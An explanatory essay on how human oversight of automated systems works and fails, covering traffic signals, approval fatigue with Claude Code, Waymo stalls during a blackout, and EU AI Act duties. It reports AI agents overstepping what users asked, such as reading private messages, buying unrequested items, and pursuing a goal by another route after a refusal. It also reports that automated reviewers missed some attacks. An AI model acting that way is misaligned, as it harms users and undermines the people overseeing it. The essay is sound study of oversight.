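Which form of oversight can work usually depends on how quickly the harm happens. A green light that is ten seconds too short builds up a queue over half an hour, so a supervisor who notices can restore the old timing. A thief needs only a minute with an unlocked door, so only requiring a person's approval before the system unlocks it would help. Weekly review is enough for the lamps, and it can also reveal a heater that warms an empty flat every Tuesday.

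### Two thousand decisions an hour

Suppose a city has 500 junctions, and software proposes one timing change at each of them every 15 minutes. An operator who had to approve all 2,000 proposals an hour would have 1.8 seconds for each, which is hardly enough to find the junction on a map. Spending three minutes on each proposal would take 100 operators.

If the operator sees only the most consequential 1% of proposals, they have three minutes for each of the 20 that arrive every hour. But something must choose that 1%. Ordinary software could flag every change of more than ten seconds. That rule is predictable, but it would miss an eight-second cut on a road that can spare only five seconds. An AI model could take each road's traffic into account, but if the same model proposed the changes, it would probably repeat its misjudgments when choosing which ones to flag.

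If ten of the 2,000 proposals are harmful and eight of them are among the 20 the operator sees, the other two take effect without review. If she rejects three-quarters of the harmful proposals she sees, she stops six, and four take effect every hour. Even if she rejected all eight, two would still take effect.

The 1% is also an average. During a flood, when mistakes could do the most damage, the software would propose larger changes. If 20% of them met the test for review, the operator would have 400 to review an hour, or nine seconds for each.

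### Why supervising is harder than it looks

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why people struggle to supervise automatic systems. It is mainly about industrial plants, where operators watched automatic controls and took over in abnormal conditions. Manual skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching may handle the controls like a beginner. Taking over also demands more skill than ordinary operation because something has already gone wrong.

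To take over, an operator also needs to know what is currently happening. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process. In the earlier traffic example, a queue filled a 300-metre block in 26 minutes. An operator who needed half an hour to understand the district's traffic would be ready only after the queue had reached the previous junction.

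Operators who watched a system constantly would know its current state, but people can't watch that way for long. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a highly motivated person can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but someone then has to notice if the alarm fails. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. For example, traffic-signal software might keep adding green time for a partly blocked lane, and operators would see little wrong until the software could add no more.

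A person cannot check a fast computer's decisions one by one as it makes them. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", and thought operators could only judge whether the decisions were acceptable overall. For traffic signals, operators would watch queues and waiting times instead of checking each green light.

Bainbridge's paper bases its argument on earlier studies and reports no new experiment. But the thirty-person experiment on levels of automation supports the argument, because people recovered worse from failures when they had not been carrying out the actions themselves. Gurugram's police often switch their signals to manual, so they at least stay in practice.

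### How often people approve without checking

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a computer's output more than it deserves. An engineer may accept poor timing for a green light because software suggested it, or overlook a flooded underpass because no alarm sounded. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms and concluded that people are generally unable to do what these policies require. Automation bias persisted even after training. Green argues that the policies can make matters worse, because a nominal human check creates a false sense of security and makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty tools.

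Approval fatigue occurs when people receive many requests, nearly all of them harmless, and stop reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this problem among users of Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run software. Users approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure doesn't prove that users are careless, since most of the requests are probably safe.

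Anthropic's experiment is stronger evidence. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. About 17% rejected it when it came early in a session, and about 5% did after 50 or more earlier requests. The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than they would on their own projects. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace most of these requests with an automated reviewer.

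People did better in an experiment with fewer requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action, and another saw only those an AI model passed on. The remaining participants wrote their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

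| Who decided what to ask about | Requests per person | Total time, including setup | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody: the assistant asked about everything | 18.0 | 142 s | 60% |
| An AI model | 10.0 | 120 s | 54% |
| The user's own rules | 10.9 | 129 s | 40% |

In this experiment, the AI model referred all seven unrequested actions and only three of the others to participants, but they approved 46% of the unrequested ones. Even a perfect choice of which 1% to review would therefore not be enough for the operator with 500 junctions to stop every unrequested action.

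Users' own rules produced the weakest result, mostly because they left most decisions open. Participants chose "ask" 114 times out of 140, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yan can't say which feature of the design caused this, and some participants joined that group after random assignment had ended. The group's result differed reliably from that of the group that decided on every action, but not from that of the AI model's group once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Some approvals may also have been sensible. All 31 people whose rules required the system to ask before phoning the airport about the flight said yes, and few would call that a failure of oversight.

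The gap between 60% and 13.6% may reflect how common the bad requests were. Yan's participants saw seven bad requests in 18, while Anthropic's testers saw one in a whole session, which is closer to what people would see with a reliable agent. The experiments differed in other ways too, including how technical the requests were.

Both rates are well below the 90% assumed earlier for the owner whose agent makes about three hazardous errors a year. If she catches 60% of them, about 1.2 a year remain, and if she catches 13.6%, about 2.6 remain. She might do better than the testers, because she would get only five or six requests a week about devices she knows.

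### What improves the odds

Asking for approval less often helps, but Anthropic's figures suggest that it is only a partial remedy. Even early in a session, after few requests, testers let through five of every six dangerous commands. Asking people to approve whole plans instead of single actions may help more. Users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Many of those rejections may be disagreements about how to do the work, so the higher rate doesn't show that people spot dangers better in a plan. Still, a household agent could present the evening's heating, cooking and locking as one plan at six o'clock and ask again only if it needed to change the plan.

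Firm rules, such as the earlier ban on starting the oven in an empty house, don't require anyone to watch the system. In Yan's experiment, "never" rules blocked all 31 of the unrequested actions they covered, but participants chose "never" for only 16 of their 140 rules.

A request also has to show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents mishandling people's files and found that problems with the user's own review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request showed a command without making its effect clear; some cases involved both. A request that reads "Unlock the front door? A message from an unknown number asked for this" is much easier to judge than one that gives only the name of a software function. Yan gave all three groups the same plain descriptions, so that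 experiment can't show how much such descriptions help.

There is less evidence on delays. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, proposes stronger warnings or a further confirmation before actions that are hard to reverse, but does not test these measures. An agent could announce that it will unlock the door in 30 seconds and let anyone cancel. If nobody hears the announcement, however, the door will still unlock, so for a door it is safer to let an unanswered request expire.

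One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent carried on with another approach. A refusal therefore has to cover the result the agent is pursuing as well as the specific command. An owner who has refused to let the agent unlock the front door shouldn't also have to refuse the back door and the garage.

Software can take over much of the checking. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers caught only six of the 116 it let through, so having a person check everything after the software would have raised the total only to 943. This comparison doesn't count safe commands that the software would have blocked. Deliberate attacks are also harder to stop. Even after improvements, the reviewer missed 7% of the synthetic attacks designed by Apollo Research, an AI safety company. Anthropic still recommends that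 people review high-stakes changes to working infrastructure themselves.

Bainbridge recommended that operators who may have to take over spend a short part of every shift controlling the system by hand, or practise on a simulator if that isn't possible. Training should teach general strategies, because simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen. Bainbridge added that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely get to practise. A city could have its operators run one district by hand for an hour each month, and count the extra delay to drivers against the AI system's benefits. When a failure develops within seconds, however, only an automatic response, such as a junction's conflict monitor, is fast enough.

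### Robotaxis at dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, a driverless taxi company, had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed and wait for the answer. Although the cars don't control the signals, these requests are an example of human approval before an action, on a large scale and in live traffic.

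Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and attributes the stalls to a backlog created by a "concentrated spike" in requests for confirmation. In a filing, Waymo (2026) told California's transport regulator that some signals failed as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble until about 5 p.m., when requests rose far above their usual level and answers slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m.

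Several details fit this account. If the cars had been unable to recognise dark signals, the trouble should have begun soon after noon. Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, as expected if the cars were waiting for an answer. SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, counted at least 63 cars that someone had to retrieve, which matches the remaining stops. SFCTA probably counted stops as cars when it reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, since that is nearly twice as many as Waymo had in the area. Waymo notes that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

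Lost connections could also explain the delay. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks, and a car that cannot reach a remote worker would wait just as long as one in a queue. Waymo's answer to the regulator doesn't mention the networks, the number of requests or the response times. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company also declined to say how long the cars had blocked traffic. A backlog is likely, but how much of the delay came from lost connections is unknown.

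A small shortage of staff is enough to cause a backlog. If remote workers can answer 20 requests a minute and 25 arrive, 100 cars are waiting after 20 minutes, and the next one waits five minutes. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That may be enough when cars need help at different times, but during a power cut hundreds need it at once.

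Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving cars, called the episode an "operational management failure" and told Fortune (2025) that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having problems. Waiting seemed cautious for each car, but it harmed other people. SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation.

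Waymo introduced the confirmation step when its fleet was much smaller. It has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests and a way to mark a district as blacked out, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. The company has in effect given its cars more authority during blackouts. Supporters of broad authority can fairly cite this as a case where asking permission did harm. But the remedy relies on human foresight, because people had to identify the situation and write a rule for it.

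A city that requires human approval for changes to its traffic signals would have to decide in advance what happens when nobody answers a request. Keeping the current timing is usually a safe default, but not if the road ahead is flooded.

### What EU law requires of cities

The security agencies' voluntary guidance on operational technology recommends human oversight. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will make oversight a legal duty for systems classed as high-risk. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse its decisions, and stop it. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

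Article 14 calls for oversight in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting, but it sets no minimum time for a decision and no maximum number of junctions per operator. It is easy to show an inspector a stop button, but much harder to show that an operator would know when to press it. Green's alternative would help because it would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, provide evidence that its planned oversight works, and submit both to public review before adopting the system.

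Under the EU's AI Act, AI used in road traffic is high-risk if its maker intends it as a safety component in managing and operating that traffic. The European Commission's reason is that a failure could endanger lives and disrupt society and the economy. The Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. Software like Nashville's, which can hold a red light when a speeding car approaches, seems to qualify. Software that adjusts green lights to shorten queues is harder to classify, because long waits can still tempt pedestrians to cross on red. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (May 2026) include a section on road traffic. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, describes the route to high-risk status for infrastructure as "narrow",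 so the Act may not cover a city's adaptive signals.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law in force since 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030, according to McCann FitzGerald. A city traffic department that installs a high-risk system in 2026 could therefore run it for almost four years before Article 14 applies, provided it makes no major changes.

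### What the law leaves open for homes

Most household agents fall outside these duties. The Act's infrastructure category includes the supply of heating, but that means networks such as district heating, not a heater in a living room. *Draft European Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, from Malta's data protection regulator (IDPC), explains that an AI system can also become high-risk as a safety component of a product covered by EU product law. This generally applies only if an outside body must assess the product before sale. An AI system that shuts off the gas in a boiler might qualify, but an agent that switches on an ordinary electric oven through Google Home probably would not, because it wasn't sold as part of the oven's safety equipment.

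Even if a home system were high-risk, the householder would have no legal duty to oversee it, because the Act's duties for users exclude personal, non-professional use. Ordinary product safety and liability law still applies, but Article 14 does not require a typical household agent to ask before it turns on the oven, explain what a command will do or give the owner time to object. The platform and the owner decide those matters between them. The exclusion would not cover a care company that runs an agent in its clients' homes, but the company would have a duty of oversight under Article 14 only if the agent counted as high-risk.
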